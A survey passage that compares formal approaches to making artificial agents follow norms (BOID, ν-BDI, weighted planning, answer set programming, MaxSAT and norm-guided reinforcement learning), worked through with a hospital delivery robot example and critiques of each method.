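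The symbol ⊙ means "or, if that is not possible". Belief and obligation rules, written in defeasible logic, determine how far down the list Alice has to go. If John is away, she still has the goal of visiting him, but she intends to visit her parents. If John is at home and the law forbids visits, she can intend to visit him, but her "social intention" is to visit her parents.

Suppose the robot's list is "ward route ⊙ detour", and N1 is the only relevant norm:

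| Attitude | Definition | Robot |
|---|---|---|
| Desire | Any listed outcome with no stronger rule against it | Ward route and detour |
| Goal | The most preferred desire | Ward route |
| Intention | The first outcome that doesn't conflict with its beliefs | Ward route |
| Social intention | The first outcome that conflicts with neither its beliefs nor its obligations | Detour |

This system computes what both a social and a selfish robot would do, whereas BOID chooses between them. The computation takes time linear in the size of the rule set, and the agent or its designer decides whether to comply. The obligation to stay out remains derivable even if the robot acts on its ordinary intention, so an auditor can compare the two. In BOID, the robot that puts desires first ends with g, w and ¬c, and its extension contains no trace of N1, which is another instance of the drowning problem.

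Conditions can also refer to attitudes, which helps with the timing of N3. If the condition is "the robot intends to enter", the obligation to mute takes effect while the robot is still at the pharmacy.

The logic gives an odd result if the robot's list contains delivery times instead of routes, such as "by noon ⊙ late". The system lets an agent apply belief rules to its obligations, so from "the robot ought to stay out" and "staying out means no delivery by noon" it derives that the robot ought not to deliver by noon. This usefully changes the robot's social intention to late delivery, but no hospital forbids delivery by noon, so the robot should not have that obligation. Without the belief rule, the robot again has a social intention to deliver by noon while being obliged to stay out.

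### BDI agents that check their plans

Few practical systems have used BOID. *BDI Reasoning with Normative Considerations* (Meneguzzi, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2015) attributes this to a lack of robust implementations, the computational cost of richer rule languages and the difficulty of predicting how large sets of rules will interact. Their system, ν-BDI, leaves the usual BDI cycle largely intact but has the agent consider norms when it selects a plan.

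Some earlier systems deleted plans that could violate a norm, or replaced the agent's goals with the fulfilment of norms. Meneguzzi and colleagues object that this restricts the agent more than the norms require. In ν-BDI, a norm can instead exclude particular ways of filling in a plan's details. Their example is a flood response in which the agent must isolate area 1, evacuate its residents to another area and send in an emergency team from a third. There are six combinations of areas to choose from. Two norms apply:

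- Do not evacuate people to an unsafe area.
- Send the emergency team from nearby, here from area 2, 3 or 4.

The agent simulates each version of the plan step by step. Isolating area 1 makes area 2 unsafe, which activates the ban on evacuating people there. The agent would miss this ban if it checked only the norms active at the start. Each version scores one point for every norm it fulfils and loses one for every norm it violates. The version that evacuates people to area 3 and sends the team from area 4 scores 2, the version that breaks both norms scores −2, and the other four score 0.

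The robot could treat its route and chime setting as details of this kind. In its simulation, entering the ward would activate N3, so the robot would favour the version of the plan with the chime off. To decide between the ward and the detour, ν-BDI can block plans that violate a norm or weigh violations against the value of achieving the goal.

In *Nu-BDI* (2012), Meneguzzi, Vasconcelos and colleagues presented an earlier version of the system, which allows selective violations when the agent can't otherwise achieve its goal. The robot meets this condition. If its goal is delivery by noon, no compliant plan exists, and the system may permit it to enter. The policy avoids unnecessary violations but doesn't require the goal to be important enough to justify a necessary one. Unless there is a further limit, the system could also permit the robot to enter with a package that isn't urgent, such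 as clean towels.

### Goal, filter or reason

These systems apply norms at different points in deliberation. In BOID, an obligation that isn't overridden becomes part of what the planner must achieve, like a goal. This suits N2, which requires the robot to do something, because once "chime on" is a goal, the planner will look for a way to switch the chime on. It suits N1 less well, because the robot satisfies "stay out of the ward" by remaining in the pharmacy, and if a desire overrides the obligation, the robot has no lasting record that it broke a rule.

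A filter is better suited to prohibitions. It would have ruled out the contractor's job for the highway official in Thomason's example, whatever the salary. But it can only remove plans, so it can't make the robot turn off its chime if no available plan includes that step. It may also remove every plan. If the detour is closed and N1 is a strict filter, the robot never plans how to cross the ward quietly.

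A norm can also be a reason that counts against an option without excluding it. BOID* and ν-BDI move toward this view, BOID* by attaching obligations to purposes and ν-BDI by using scores. The robot can then enter for an urgent dose but not for clean towels. The risk is that a large enough benefit can justify any violation, and the official may have reasoned this way.

A hospital can treat its norms differently. It could use a filter for rules that no delivery could justify breaking, such as a ban on entering an operating theatre during surgery. N2 and N3 could add goals to whichever route the robot is considering, so that the planner looks for the right chime setting. N1 seems best treated as a reason, since a life-saving drug would justify waking a few patients. The hospital then has to decide how much an intrusion counts against a late dose, which it can't do just by ranking obligations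 above or below desires.

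## Choosing a plan by weighing goals against violations

A hospital can weigh an intrusion against a late dose by measuring both on one scale. *Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents (Full Edition)* (Shams, De Vos and colleagues, 2017) presents a planning agent that does this. Each goal has a value, each norm has a penalty for violating it, and the agent chooses a plan with the highest total value after penalties are subtracted. The agent generates its own plans, including ones that break norms, whereas BDI agents mostly select from plans that a programmer has written in advance.

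### Goals with values and norms with costs

A problem for the agent is a tuple (FL, Δ, A, G, N). FL contains the facts that can change and Δ the ones that are true at the start. The other three components are sets of actions, goals and norms:

- An action ⟨pr, ps, d⟩ adds a duration d to the usual preconditions pr and effects ps. The preconditions must hold until the action ends, and only then do the effects occur. Actions can overlap, but no two can start at the same moment.
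- A goal ⟨r, v⟩ has requirements r and a value v.
- A norm ⟨o, a, b, dl, c⟩ means that once the agent has finished action a, it must start action b within dl time units or incur the cost c. With f in place of o, it must not start b during that time.

A plan is an executable sequence of actions that achieves at least one goal. Its utility is:

Utility(π) = sum of the values of the goals π achieves − sum of the costs of the norms π violates

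In the paper's example, an agent plans the response to an earthquake. Running a hospital is worth 25 and organising a survivors' camp is worth 18. The agent must not start building a shelter within 3 time units of detecting a shock (penalty 5), and it must stop the water supply within 2 time units of detecting poison (penalty 10). A plan that only runs the hospital scores 25. Another plan achieves both goals but violates the building ban twice, because each detected shock starts a new ban and two are in force when building begins. It scores 25 + 18 − 5 − 5 = 33. The best plan achieves both goals without a violation and scores 43.

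The definitions leave two loopholes. First, a goal counts as achieved if its requirements hold at a single moment, so the agent could open the hospital, collect its 25 points and then cut off the water. Second, detecting poison is one of the agent's own actions, and neither goal requires it. Testing the water can therefore only lower the agent's utility, so an agent that maximises utility has no reason to test.

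Shams, De Vos and colleagues (2019), in *Argumentation-based Reasoning about Plans, Maintenance Goals and Norms*, close the first loophole by giving each goal a period during which its requirements must hold. With these periods they can also define when goals and norms conflict:

- Two goals conflict if they require opposite facts at overlapping times.
- A goal conflicts with an obligation if the required action undoes part of the goal, and complying on time always means doing so while the goal has to hold.
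- A goal conflicts with a prohibition if the forbidden action would bring about part of the goal when it is needed.
- Two obligations conflict if their actions are incompatible and one action takes up the whole period allowed for the other.
- An obligation conflicts with a prohibition on the same action if the prohibition covers the whole period in which the agent has to act.

The robot's main problem is that its goal of delivery by noon conflicts with prohibition N1. The 2017 agent generates the possible plans without needing to identify such conflicts first. A conflict shows up in a plan as a missed goal or a penalty for a violation.

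### The robot's scores

Suppose delivery by noon is worth 10, and the penalties for violating N1, N2 and N3 are 6, 3 and 3. The last column shows the scores if the hospital doubles the penalty for N1.

| Option | Goal value | Norms violated | Score, N1 costs 6 | Score, N1 costs 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ward, chime off | 10 | N1 | 4 | −2 |
| Ward, chime on | 10 | N1 and N3 | 1 | −5 |
| Detour, chime on | 0 | None | 0 | 0 |
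| Detour, chime off | 0 | N2 | −3 | −3 |

If the penalty for violating N1 is 6, the robot crosses the ward quietly. It chooses a different plan once the penalty exceeds 10, the value of the delivery. It never chooses the noisy crossing or the silent detour, whatever the numbers are.

The costs of N2 and N3 matter as soon as something breaks. Suppose N1 costs 12 and the chime is stuck on "off". The robot can then choose only between the silent ward route at −2 and the silent detour at −3, so it goes through the ward, past the sleeping patients, even though the hospital raised the cost of N1 to keep it out. The hospital may accept this result, but it probably didn't consider it when choosing the numbers.

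Under a strict ordering that puts norms first, the robot takes the detour with its chime on even if the delivery is worth 1,000. If N1 also ranks above N2, a robot with a silent chime takes the detour too. Such an ordering makes the robot's behavior easier to predict, but an urgent patient has to wait, as with BOID's social robot.

The 2017 definition of a plan doesn't quite fit this example. If delivery by noon is the only goal, neither detour achieves a goal, so neither counts as a plan, and the robot would enter the ward however large the penalty for violating N1. Adding a second goal, "deliver the medicine at all", solves this. All four options achieve it, so they all count as plans and their scores rise by the same amount.

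N3 also needs careful wording. The period for complying starts when the triggering action ends, so if crossing the ward were the trigger, the robot would have to mute its chime after leaving. "Go to the ward door" is a better trigger. The robot reaches the door at 11:52, spends a minute muting the chime (every action takes at least one time unit) and delivers at 11:59. If the robot muted the chime on the way to the door, the system would record a violation, because it would have acted before the period began. N2 is about a state, the chime being on, and Shams and colleagues leave such norms for future work.

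### Finding the best plan with answer set programming

In answer set programming, a programmer describes what counts as a solution, and a solver returns "answer sets", each of which represents one. Shams and colleagues translate the planning problem into such a program as follows:

1. They number the states from 0 to a maximum and list the facts true in state 0.
2. One rule carries every fact over to the next state unless an action ends it. This deals with the frame problem.
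3. A "choice rule" lets the solver execute or skip each action in each state.
4. Constraints discard answer sets in which an action lacks its preconditions, incompatible actions overlap or no goal is achieved.
5. Further rules mark each triggered norm as complied with or violated.
6. An optimisation statement selects the answer sets with the highest utility.

They prove that the answer sets correspond to the plans and present the program as a proof of concept. The user still has to find a suitable maximum length by trial and error.

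Search time was a serious problem for an earlier planner of this kind. In *Introducing Norms into Practical Reasoning Agents*, Panagiotidi (2014) had an agent deliver two pizzas under norms against driving the wrong way down a street, delivering late and speeding. Most runs had to search more than 100,000 states, and some needed a limit of a million states. Runs took up to five minutes, and some never finished. Panagiotidi revised the norms' semantics and switched planners to overcome this.

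### Weak constraints and the deontic paradoxes

Answer set programs can also rank solutions with weak constraints, which a solution may violate. Each constraint has a weight, which is the penalty for violating it, and a priority level. The solver first minimises the total weight of violations at the highest level, then uses the next level to break ties, and so on. A programmer can therefore use weights, strict priorities or both.

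*Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter, 2023) applies this to the standard puzzles of deontic logic. All its programs share a core in which the solver guesses whether each action is obligatory, whether it is forbidden and whether the agent does it. Hard constraints exclude answer sets where an action is both obligatory and forbidden, or where the agent omits an obligatory action or performs a forbidden one. Weak constraints at the lowest level discourage needless obligations and prohibitions. A norm is a weak constraint at a higher level that penalises any answer set lacking the corresponding obligation.

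For Ross's paradox, the program adds a penalty if mailing the letter is not obligatory. Both of the best answer sets contain the obligation to mail it, and neither contains an obligation to burn it. They differ only in whether the agent also burns the letter. Adding a constraint that nobody can both mail and burn the letter removes the answer set in which the agent does both.

In Plato's dilemma, a woman has promised to meet a friend for dinner, but her child needs to go to hospital. The programmers put helping the child at level 3 and dinner at level 2, and add that she can't do both. This leaves only one best answer set, in which she must help the child and does so.

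In this version of the cottage rules, a seaside location replaces the dog, and the ban on fences has a built-in exception for cottages by the sea. The colour rule penalises answer sets in which there is a fence but no obligation to have a white one. Hatschka and colleagues switch this rule off by the sea too, because an owner with a fence there has violated nothing. Treating N3 the same way would let a robot that enters to raise a fire alarm leave its chime on.

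The method has a drawback that isn't apparent in the puzzles. Because every obligation in an answer set must be fulfilled, an obligation that is overridden in a conflict disappears from the answer set. The mother has no obligation to meet her friend, and the owner of an inland fence has no obligation not to have one. This is the drowning problem again, and the violation is recorded only in the penalty that the solver adds up.

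The approach is fast enough for a simple game. Hatschka and colleagues compared their program with Neufeld's older normative supervisor, which uses defeasible deontic logic, by filtering the moves of a trained Pac-man player that was forbidden to eat ghosts. Over 1,000 games, the average running time with their program was 6.7 seconds, and the player ate about 0.03 ghosts per game. With Neufeld's supervisor, the figures were 10.1 seconds and 0.04 ghosts.

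### Norms that depend on what the agent believes

The robot has so far known all the relevant facts, but Engesser and Ciabattoni use weighted norms for an agent that doesn't. Their logic adds an operator B, where Bp means that the agent believes p. If the agent doesn't believe that p is false, it considers p possible. A designer can therefore distinguish "don't move right if you believe there is a cyclist" from "don't move right if you can't rule out a cyclist". Only the second norm applies when the car is unsure whether there is a cyclist.

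They call the agent's task the Doxastic Norm Compliance Optimization Problem ("doxastic" means "concerning belief"). It specifies:

- which facts and beliefs are fixed as true or false, whatever the agent does;
- which propositions the agent decides, and which combinations of decisions are possible;
- a set of norms, each with a positive whole number as its weight.

A decision's violation score is the total weight of the norms it violates. If the agent's beliefs don't settle the score, the agent uses the highest one consistent with them. A subjectively optimal decision has the lowest worst-case score given the agent's beliefs, while an objectively optimal one has the lowest score given the actual facts.

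The problem contains no goals, but a designer can add delivery by noon as a norm with weight 10. The robot's options then have total violation weights of 6 (ward, chime off), 9 (ward, chime on), 10 (detour, chime on) and 13 (detour, chime off), the same order as before.

In the main example, a self-driving car knows that an emergency vehicle is approaching from behind but not whether there is a cyclist on its right. It ought to move right if an emergency vehicle is coming (weight 1) and must not move right if there is a cyclist (weight 2).

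| Decision | Cost with a cyclist | Cost without a cyclist | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move right | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Don't move right | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Subjectively, the car should not move right. This is also objectively best if there is a cyclist, but if there is none, the car objectively should have moved right.

Engesser and Ciabattoni choose the worst case because they consider the best case unrealistic and see no justification for averaging over possibilities that may not be equally likely. This makes the car cautious but insensitive to the odds. It would block an ambulance over a one-in-a-thousand chance of a cyclist, whereas minimising expected cost would mean moving right whenever that chance is below one half. The caution also depends on the weights. If letting the ambulance through had a weight of 3, the car would move right even if the cyclist were certain to be there.

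### When the subjective and objective optima coincide

The two optima can differ because the norms refer to facts that the car may not know. The paper therefore also gives a version in which both norms refer to the car's beliefs and have weight 1:

- Move right if you believe an emergency vehicle is coming and you can rule out a cyclist.
- Don't move right if you can't rule out a cyclist.

Suppose there is no cyclist, but the car can't rule one out. Moving right now has a penalty of 1 and not moving has a penalty of 0, both subjectively and objectively. The two norms never apply at the same time, so the car doesn't need to rank them.

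Engesser and Ciabattoni prove that the two optima always coincide if the problem meets three conditions:

- It is decision-sound. The agent has at least one possible decision, and every possible decision is consistent with the facts, beliefs and norms.
- It is local. The norms' conditions refer only to the agent's own beliefs. The agent also has a definite belief about whether each norm exists and whether its content is true, unless it decides these itself.
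- It is truthful. The agent's beliefs about the fixed facts are correct, though it may have no belief about some of them.

The proof is sound, but locality achieves the agreement by changing the norms. The car is no better informed than before and the ambulance is still stuck behind it, but the delay no longer counts as a violation. That seems fair to a car that had no way of checking for a cyclist, but it also excuses one that never looked, much as the earthquake agent avoids an obligation by not testing the water. The logic can't express an obligation to have a particular belief, so a designer who wants the car to look has to represent looking as an action and require that action.

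For decision-sound, local problems, the agent can find its best decision with an existing weighted partial MaxSAT solver. The solver takes hard logical clauses and weighted soft ones, satisfies all the hard clauses, and minimises the total weight of the soft clauses it breaks. The translation into MaxSAT replaces the agent's fixed beliefs with their truth values. For each norm n, it adds a variable zₙ, a hard constraint that makes zₙ true exactly when the agent violates n, and a soft clause ¬zₙ with the norm's weight.

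In the belief-based example, the car can't violate the norm that requires it to move, because that norm's condition is false. It violates the other norm if and only if it moves right. The solver therefore sets "move right" to false, at a total cost of 0. The translation takes polynomial time, but solving MaxSAT is hard in general. Engesser and Ciabattoni have not yet implemented the method or tested how it scales.

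### Where the weights come from

All these systems take the weights as given, and different weights can produce very different behaviour. Two of Panagiotidi's experiments used the same pizza deadlines and the same weights for fines and penalty points. With a weight of 8 on time, the agent sped and delivered late but respected the one-way streets. With a weight of 13, it also drove the wrong way. Traffic law doesn't specify the right weights. Panagiotidi describes them as the agent's "character" and leaves it to the designer to balance them.

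One reply is that the exact numbers rarely matter. When the chime works, the robot's choice depends only on whether the penalty for violating N1 exceeds the value of the delivery. A hospital can settle that by asking its staff whether this delivery would justify entering the ward, without deciding whether the penalty for an intrusion should be 6 or 7. But the number of such questions grows with the number of norms, because penalties add up, and the case of the silent chime shows how easy it is to miss one.

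The 2019 paper by Shams and colleagues replaces the numbers with a partial order of preference over goals and norms. The agent treats each plan as an argument for following it. A goal the plan misses, or a norm it violates, attacks that argument. Conflicting goals and norms also attack each other, but an attack fails if its target is strictly preferred to the attacker. A plan is justified if the agent can consistently accept its argument, which requires rejecting everything that successfully attacks it.

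For the robot, this gives the following results:

- Crossing the ward with the chime on is never justified, because N3 attacks it and nothing attacks N3.
- The silent detour is never justified either, because N2 attacks it and nothing attacks N2.
- N1 attacks the quiet crossing, and the goal of delivery by noon attacks N1. The crossing is justified unless N1 is strictly preferred to the goal.
- The goal attacks the detour with the chime on, and N1 attacks the goal. This detour is justified unless the goal is strictly preferred to N1.

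The method discards the two bad options and bases the remaining choice on a single comparison, as a theory of practical reasoning should. The robot can also explain its choice in terms a nurse can understand: "I entered because delivery by noon matters more than N1." If the hospital expresses no preference between the two, both remaining options are justified.

However, the results depend on how the designer writes the goal. The definition of a conflict covers only the immediate effects of a forbidden action. Crossing the ward gets the robot to its destination but doesn't hand over the medicine, so the goal has to list "at the destination" among its requirements. Otherwise the system finds no conflict between N1 and the goal, nothing counters the attacks on the two serious options, and no plan is justified.

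### Can many small violations outweigh a grave one?

If an agent scores a plan by adding up the values of the goals it achieves and subtracting penalties for violations, many minor goals can together outweigh a serious violation. Suppose a hospital sets the penalty for entering an operating theatre during surgery at 100, and a robot is carrying eleven packages, each worth 10 if it arrives on time. If the only fast route leads through the theatre, the robot will interrupt the operation. The eleven deliveries are worth 110 together, which exceeds the penalty, even though no single delivery would justify the violation.

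Levels prevent such results. Hatschka and colleagues advise programmers to put one obligation at a higher level than another if it is strictly more important, and they give a procedure for computing the levels from a list of such comparisons. If several lesser obligations together can matter as much as a graver one, the programmer should put them all at the same level and use weights. For example, three lesser obligations might have weight 1 each and the graver one weight 3. Weights alone can also have the same effect as levels if the number of possible violations is limited, since the programmer can give the graver norm a weight greater than the total weight of all possible lesser violations.

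Strict priority can go wrong in the opposite direction, because the smallest risk to a high-level norm outweighs everything below it. When Pac-man was allowed to eat the orange ghost but not the blue one, the player filtered by weak constraints won 90.6 per cent of its games, compared with 94 per cent with the older supervisor. Hatschka and colleagues think this is probably because their player will lose a game to avoid eating a ghost. That is acceptable in Pac-man, but in a hospital the same policy could cause a patient to miss a dose.

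Combining levels and weights seems best for the robot. The ban on entering a theatre during surgery can have its own level, while N1, N2, N3 and the delivery share a lower level and are weighted against each other. This requires every obligation to be comparable with every other, which Hatschka and colleagues acknowledge may not be possible for some sets of norms. The 2019 system, by contrast, can leave two norms unranked.

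### Is a norm with a price still a norm?

Panagiotidi's thesis opens with a line from Chief Joseph: "I will obey every law, or submit to the penalty." An agent that maximises utility treats obeying and submitting to the penalty as two acceptable ways of dealing with a law, and picks whichever has the higher utility, as Thomason's highway official may have done. One could object that a rule with this effect is merely a charge for entering the ward, like a parking fee.

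The objection is strongest if the cost represents a punishment. Panagiotidi notes that an agent could halve the cost of a violation if the chance of discovery is one half, though the agent's own morals may lead it to ignore that chance. Suppose violating N1 has a cost of 12. A robot that applies the discount stays out of the ward when a nurse is watching, but enters when the chance of discovery drops to one half and the expected cost falls to 6. Learning agents that receive penalties for violations raise a similar problem.

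The discount makes no sense if the weight measures how bad the violation is, because an intrusion wakes the patients whether or not anyone reports it. Engesser and Ciabattoni treat their weights as measures of harm. A hospital that assigns a weight to N1 should therefore base it on what an intrusion does to patients and tell the robot nothing about its chances of being caught.

A violation can also have consequences beyond lowering a plan's score. Panagiotidi's planner rejects any plan that breaks a norm without repairing the violation, for instance by paying a fine, so the agent can't just accept a lower score. In Engesser and Ciabattoni's logic, the prohibition on moving right remains true even if the car moves right because that is the lesser evil. The car can then report that it did something forbidden, rather than something permitted for a fee, like parking. The weak-constraint programs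 lose this distinction when they drop the outweighed obligation.

Some norms, such as the ban on interrupting surgery, should not be weighed against goals and work better as strict filters. Shams and colleagues reject such "regimentation" as a general policy, but their program already has hard constraints that exclude impossible plans, and a designer could add one for the operating theatre. If no plan could achieve any goal without interrupting surgery, the solver would return no plan and the robot would have to ask for help.

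## Norms in reinforcement learning

The planners described so far start with a list of actions and their effects. A real hospital robot may not know how often the lift breaks down or how long a crowded corridor takes to cross, but it can find out by trying. Reinforcement learning methods let an agent learn to act through trial and error, guided by numerical rewards. The designer expresses the robot's goal as a reward function and has to decide where in the system to include the norms.

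### Rewards, policies and penalties

The standard model is a Markov decision process, a tuple ⟨S, A, R, P⟩:

- S is a set of states and A a set of actions.
- R(s, a) is the reward for doing action a in state s.
- P(s, a, s′) is the probability that doing a in s leads to s′.

A policy assigns an action to every state. Its value is the expected sum of future rewards, where a reward t steps away is multiplied by γᵗ, with γ between 0 and 1. Many learners estimate Q(s, a), the expected total from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards, and choose the action with the highest estimate.

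Suppose the robot receives 10 for delivery by noon. The simplest way to add N1 is to subtract 6 whenever the robot enters the ward. As with the scores in weighted planning, a large enough reward can then justify any violation. Discounting also reduces the penalties for distant violations. With γ = 0.99, a penalty a hundred steps ahead counts for only 37 per cent of its full value. In the doctoral thesis *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, Benoît Alcaraz therefore advises setting γ to 1 for violations if every run eventually ends.

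Someone also has to decide which actions to penalize in which states. This is difficult when norms have exceptions and depend on definitions, and deontic logic is most useful for this part of the problem.

### Removing forbidden actions

Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, in *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, leave the rewards alone and check the actions of an agent that has already finished training. Their test case is Pac-Man, an arcade game in which the player collects food in a maze and avoids ghosts. After eating a "power pellet", the player can eat the ghosts for 200 points each. A "vegan" version of the game forbids this. At every step, the supervisor does the following:

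1. It translates the state into facts, such as the positions of Pac-Man and the ghosts.
2. It combines these facts with norms written in defeasible deontic logic. Some of the rules connect the ban to particular moves. For example, if a ghost that Pac-Man can eat is close enough to the cell to the north, moving north counts as eating it.
3. A theorem prover derives which moves are forbidden.
4. The supervisor removes those moves, and the trained policy chooses the best of the rest.
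5. If no moves are left, the supervisor scores each one by subtracting the number of norms it violates from the number it complies with. It then selects the "lesser evil".

The rules in step 2 are deliberately cautious because Pac-Man can't predict where a ghost will go next. Since the norms are separate from the policy, a hospital could change a rule without retraining its robot, and the prover's reasoning shows which norm excluded an action. However, the lesser-evil score weights every norm equally, so other things being equal, it favours breaking one serious rule over breaking two trivial ones.

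The supervisor also does not plan ahead. A robot trained only for fast delivery goes to the ward door, where the supervisor stops it. If it then returns to the pharmacy and takes the detour, it delivers at 12:15. If it had taken the detour from the start, it would have delivered at 12:11.

### Learning from violations

Neufeld gives the agent this foresight by using the same prover during training, a method called norm-guided reinforcement learning. A second reward function returns −1 if the prover derives that the agent's action is forbidden in the current state, and 0 otherwise. The agent learns two estimates, Qₓ for its task and Q_N for violations. A policy is "ethical" if it has the best possible value for the second reward function, and "ethical-optimal" if it also earns the most task reward of all ethical policies. Neufeld compares two ways of combining the estimates:

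- Weighted-sum learning chooses the action with the highest Qₓ + wQ_N, where w is a positive weight.
- Lexicographic learning keeps only the actions with the highest Q_N and chooses the one with the highest Qₓ among them.

If an ethical policy exists, the lexicographic rule gives an ethical-optimal policy, and so does the weighted sum for a suitable w. Neufeld also proves that the size of the penalty doesn't affect which policies are ethical, because changing it from −1 to −50 multiplies every policy's violation score by 50. However, the designer still has to find a large enough w for the weighted sum.

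In the experiments, the ban on eating ghosts followed from three rules: Pac-Man must be benevolent, eating a person is not benevolent, and eating a ghost counts as eating a person. The agents trained for 9,000 games on the small maze, a 5 × 3 grid with one ghost, and for 300 games on the large maze, which had two ghosts. Neufeld then tested each agent over 1,000 games.

| Agent | Small maze: games won | Small maze: average score | Small maze: ghosts eaten per game | Large maze: games won | Large maze: average score | Large maze: ghosts eaten per game |
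|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learner | 68.5% | 442 | 0.851 | 90.8% | 1,546 | 1.669 |
| Ordinary learner with supervisor | 46.6% | 25 | 0 | 91.1% | 1,216 | 0.043 |
| Weighted sum | 82.0% | 434 | 0.142 | 91.9% | 1,228 | 0.034 |
| Weighted sum with supervisor | 86.3% | 448 | 0.001 | 90.4% | 1,204 | 0.021 |

In the small maze, the supervisor stopped the ordinary learner from eating ghosts, but the agent then lost most of its games because it had learned to play a game in which eating ghosts paid off. The norm-guided agent played much better but still ate a ghost in about one game in seven. With the supervisor added, it ate only one ghost in 1,000 games, by accident, when it collided with the ghost just as it ate the power pellet. Most of the earlier violations were therefore avoidable, and training had not produced the ethical policy that the theory describes. Since training fell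 short even on a board with 15 cells, a hospital should not rely on it alone.

Lexicographic learning gave the same results as the weighted sum in the small maze. In the large one, it kept Pac-Man at its starting position, where it couldn't eat a ghost. Here too, the smallest risk of violating a top-priority norm outweighed everything else. A robot that gave N1 this priority might never leave the pharmacy, because any trip could end in the ward by mistake.

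Alcaraz's remedy keeps every action whose expected violations are within a margin δ of the lowest. In one test, a simulated taxi with δ = 1 took a short cut across a pavement, while a stricter one went round. The margin applies to each decision separately, so a taxi could use the margin again at the next short cut.

### One penalty for two violations

Norm-guided learning has trouble with contrary-to-duty norms such as N3. Neufeld explains the problem with three mutually exclusive actions, which for the robot can be the detour, a quiet crossing and a noisy crossing. An obligation to take the detour therefore makes both crossings forbidden. N3 would favour the quiet one, but N3 is defeasible, and the strict rules that make the actions mutually exclusive defeat it. Both crossings therefore receive the same penalty of −1, so if muting the chime takes any time, a robot that crosses the ward learns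 to do so noisily.

Giving each norm its own penalty solves this. Engesser and Ciabattoni point out that violating both the primary and the secondary obligation then always incurs a larger total penalty than violating only the primary one, whatever positive weights the designer chooses. The exact weights matter only when other norms interact with these two. In *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving*, Neufeld (2024) adds violation counting to widen the range of normative systems from which an agent can learn.

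### Triggers and deadlines

The prover also checks each action using only the current state. Suppose a robot that has entered the ward must report this before its shift ends. Once the robot is back in the corridor, its position is the same as if it had never entered, so the state may not show that it still has to report. During the shift, no single step without a report breaks the rule. A supervisor that checks one step at a time can therefore intervene only at the last moment, when the robot may be too far from the nurses' desk to report in time.

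Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024), in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, judge whole sequences of states instead. They describe each violation by a formula of temporal logic. With e for "the robot enters", r for "it reports" and d for "the shift ends", the formula here is:

◇(e ∧ (¬r U d))

In this logic, ◇ means "at some point" and U means "until", so the formula is true if the robot enters at some point and then doesn't report before the shift ends. A standard procedure turns the formula into an automaton with three states: no report owed, report owed, and violation. The learner's state now includes the automaton's state, so the robot can learn to connect a penalty at the deadline with its earlier failure to report.

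After a missed deadline, the automaton returns to its initial state, where it can detect the next violation. For a continuing duty, such as keeping the chime off throughout a visit to the ward, it returns to its previous state, and the robot receives another penalty for each noisy step.

The method punishes violations but doesn't reward compliance, because an agent technically complies with a norm even when the norm doesn't apply. A robot rewarded for every step outside the ward could collect more reward by wandering the corridors and postponing its delivery. Neufeld and colleagues report that the method handled contrary-to-duty obligations, exceptions and obligations with a time element in their case studies.

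*Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*, by Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, presents a later version that makes each norm a separate objective, because tuning penalties by trial and error made it hard to enforce a ranking of norms. But norms that need memory can greatly increase the number of estimates that ordinary Q-learning stores, since it keeps one for every action in every state. Ten norms that each need two memory states can multiply the number of states by 1,024.

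In *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026) replace the table with neural networks and search automatically for suitable penalties. They also relax the strict ranking of norms, so that a large improvement in compliance with a lesser norm can outweigh a slight loss in compliance with a more important one. They report better overall performance, but their test world is still small, a Pac-Man maze with 55 food pellets and two ghosts.

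### Constraints on a whole policy

A hospital may want a guarantee such as "with a probability of at least 0.95, the robot reaches the patient without entering the ward", which penalties don't directly provide. In *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Alena Makarova and Houssam Abbas (2025) express norms in this form and look for the policy that earns the most reward while satisfying them.

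Unrolling the decision process into a tree connects these norms to STIT logic. Each visit to a state becomes a moment, each available action becomes a choice, and the rewards determine the values of the histories. An agent ought to see to it that φ if φ is true when the agent follows a policy with the highest expected value.

If the only reward were for delivery, this definition would oblige the agent to do whatever best serves delivery, including crossing the ward. Makarova and Abbas therefore distinguish the mission reward from an implicit "deontic" reward that underlies the norm. The agent should maximise the mission reward among the policies that maximise the deontic one. Nobody has to write down the deontic reward, because the algorithm uses φ as a constraint. Makarova and Abbas acknowledge that neither their main theorem nor its proof uses the part of the theory specific to STIT. The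 algorithm finds the policy by ordinary methods for probabilistic systems, and STIT gives the constraint its meaning as an obligation.

The algorithm handles constraints of the form "with probability at least λ, Φ stays true until Ψ becomes true":

1. Start with a policy that satisfies the constraint.
2. At each state, calculate for every action the probability that Φ stays true until Ψ does, if the agent takes that action and then follows the current policy.
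3. Discard the actions for which this probability is below λ, unless success is impossible from that state anyway.
4. Switch to the remaining action with the highest expected reward if this improves on the current policy.
5. Stop when a pass through all the states changes nothing.

According to the theorem, the algorithm converges to a policy that satisfies the constraint and is locally optimal, meaning that changing the action in any single state cannot increase the reward without breaking the constraint. The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, and the algorithm must be given the transition probabilities. A robot that is still learning how reliable the lift is would have to estimate them first.

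The proof also has a gap, because checking each state against λ doesn't guarantee that the whole policy satisfies the constraint. Suppose the robot must deliver with a probability of at least 0.5, and the lift gets it upstairs half the time. Upstairs, one corridor always leads to the patient, while another does so half the time but earns more reward. With the safe corridor, the probability of delivery is 0.5, which just meets the constraint. From upstairs, the risky corridor also leads to the patient with a probability of 0.5, so step 3 keeps it and step 4 selects it. The probability of delivery from the pharmacy then falls to 0.25. Checking the probability from the starting state before each switch would close the gap.

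Makarova and Abbas tested the algorithm on two decision processes, with four and six states, which are small enough that the best policy can be found by trying every policy. The algorithm found the best policy in the smaller process. In the larger one, it stopped at a policy that satisfied the constraint but earned less than the maximum reward. Occasional random choices helped it escape such policies. For a norm that required a probability of at least 0.85 of avoiding a hazard until reaching a goal, the algorithm found the best policy in 42 of 100 runs with the most successful setting. This result, with only six states, gives little reason to expect the algorithm to work well in a real building.

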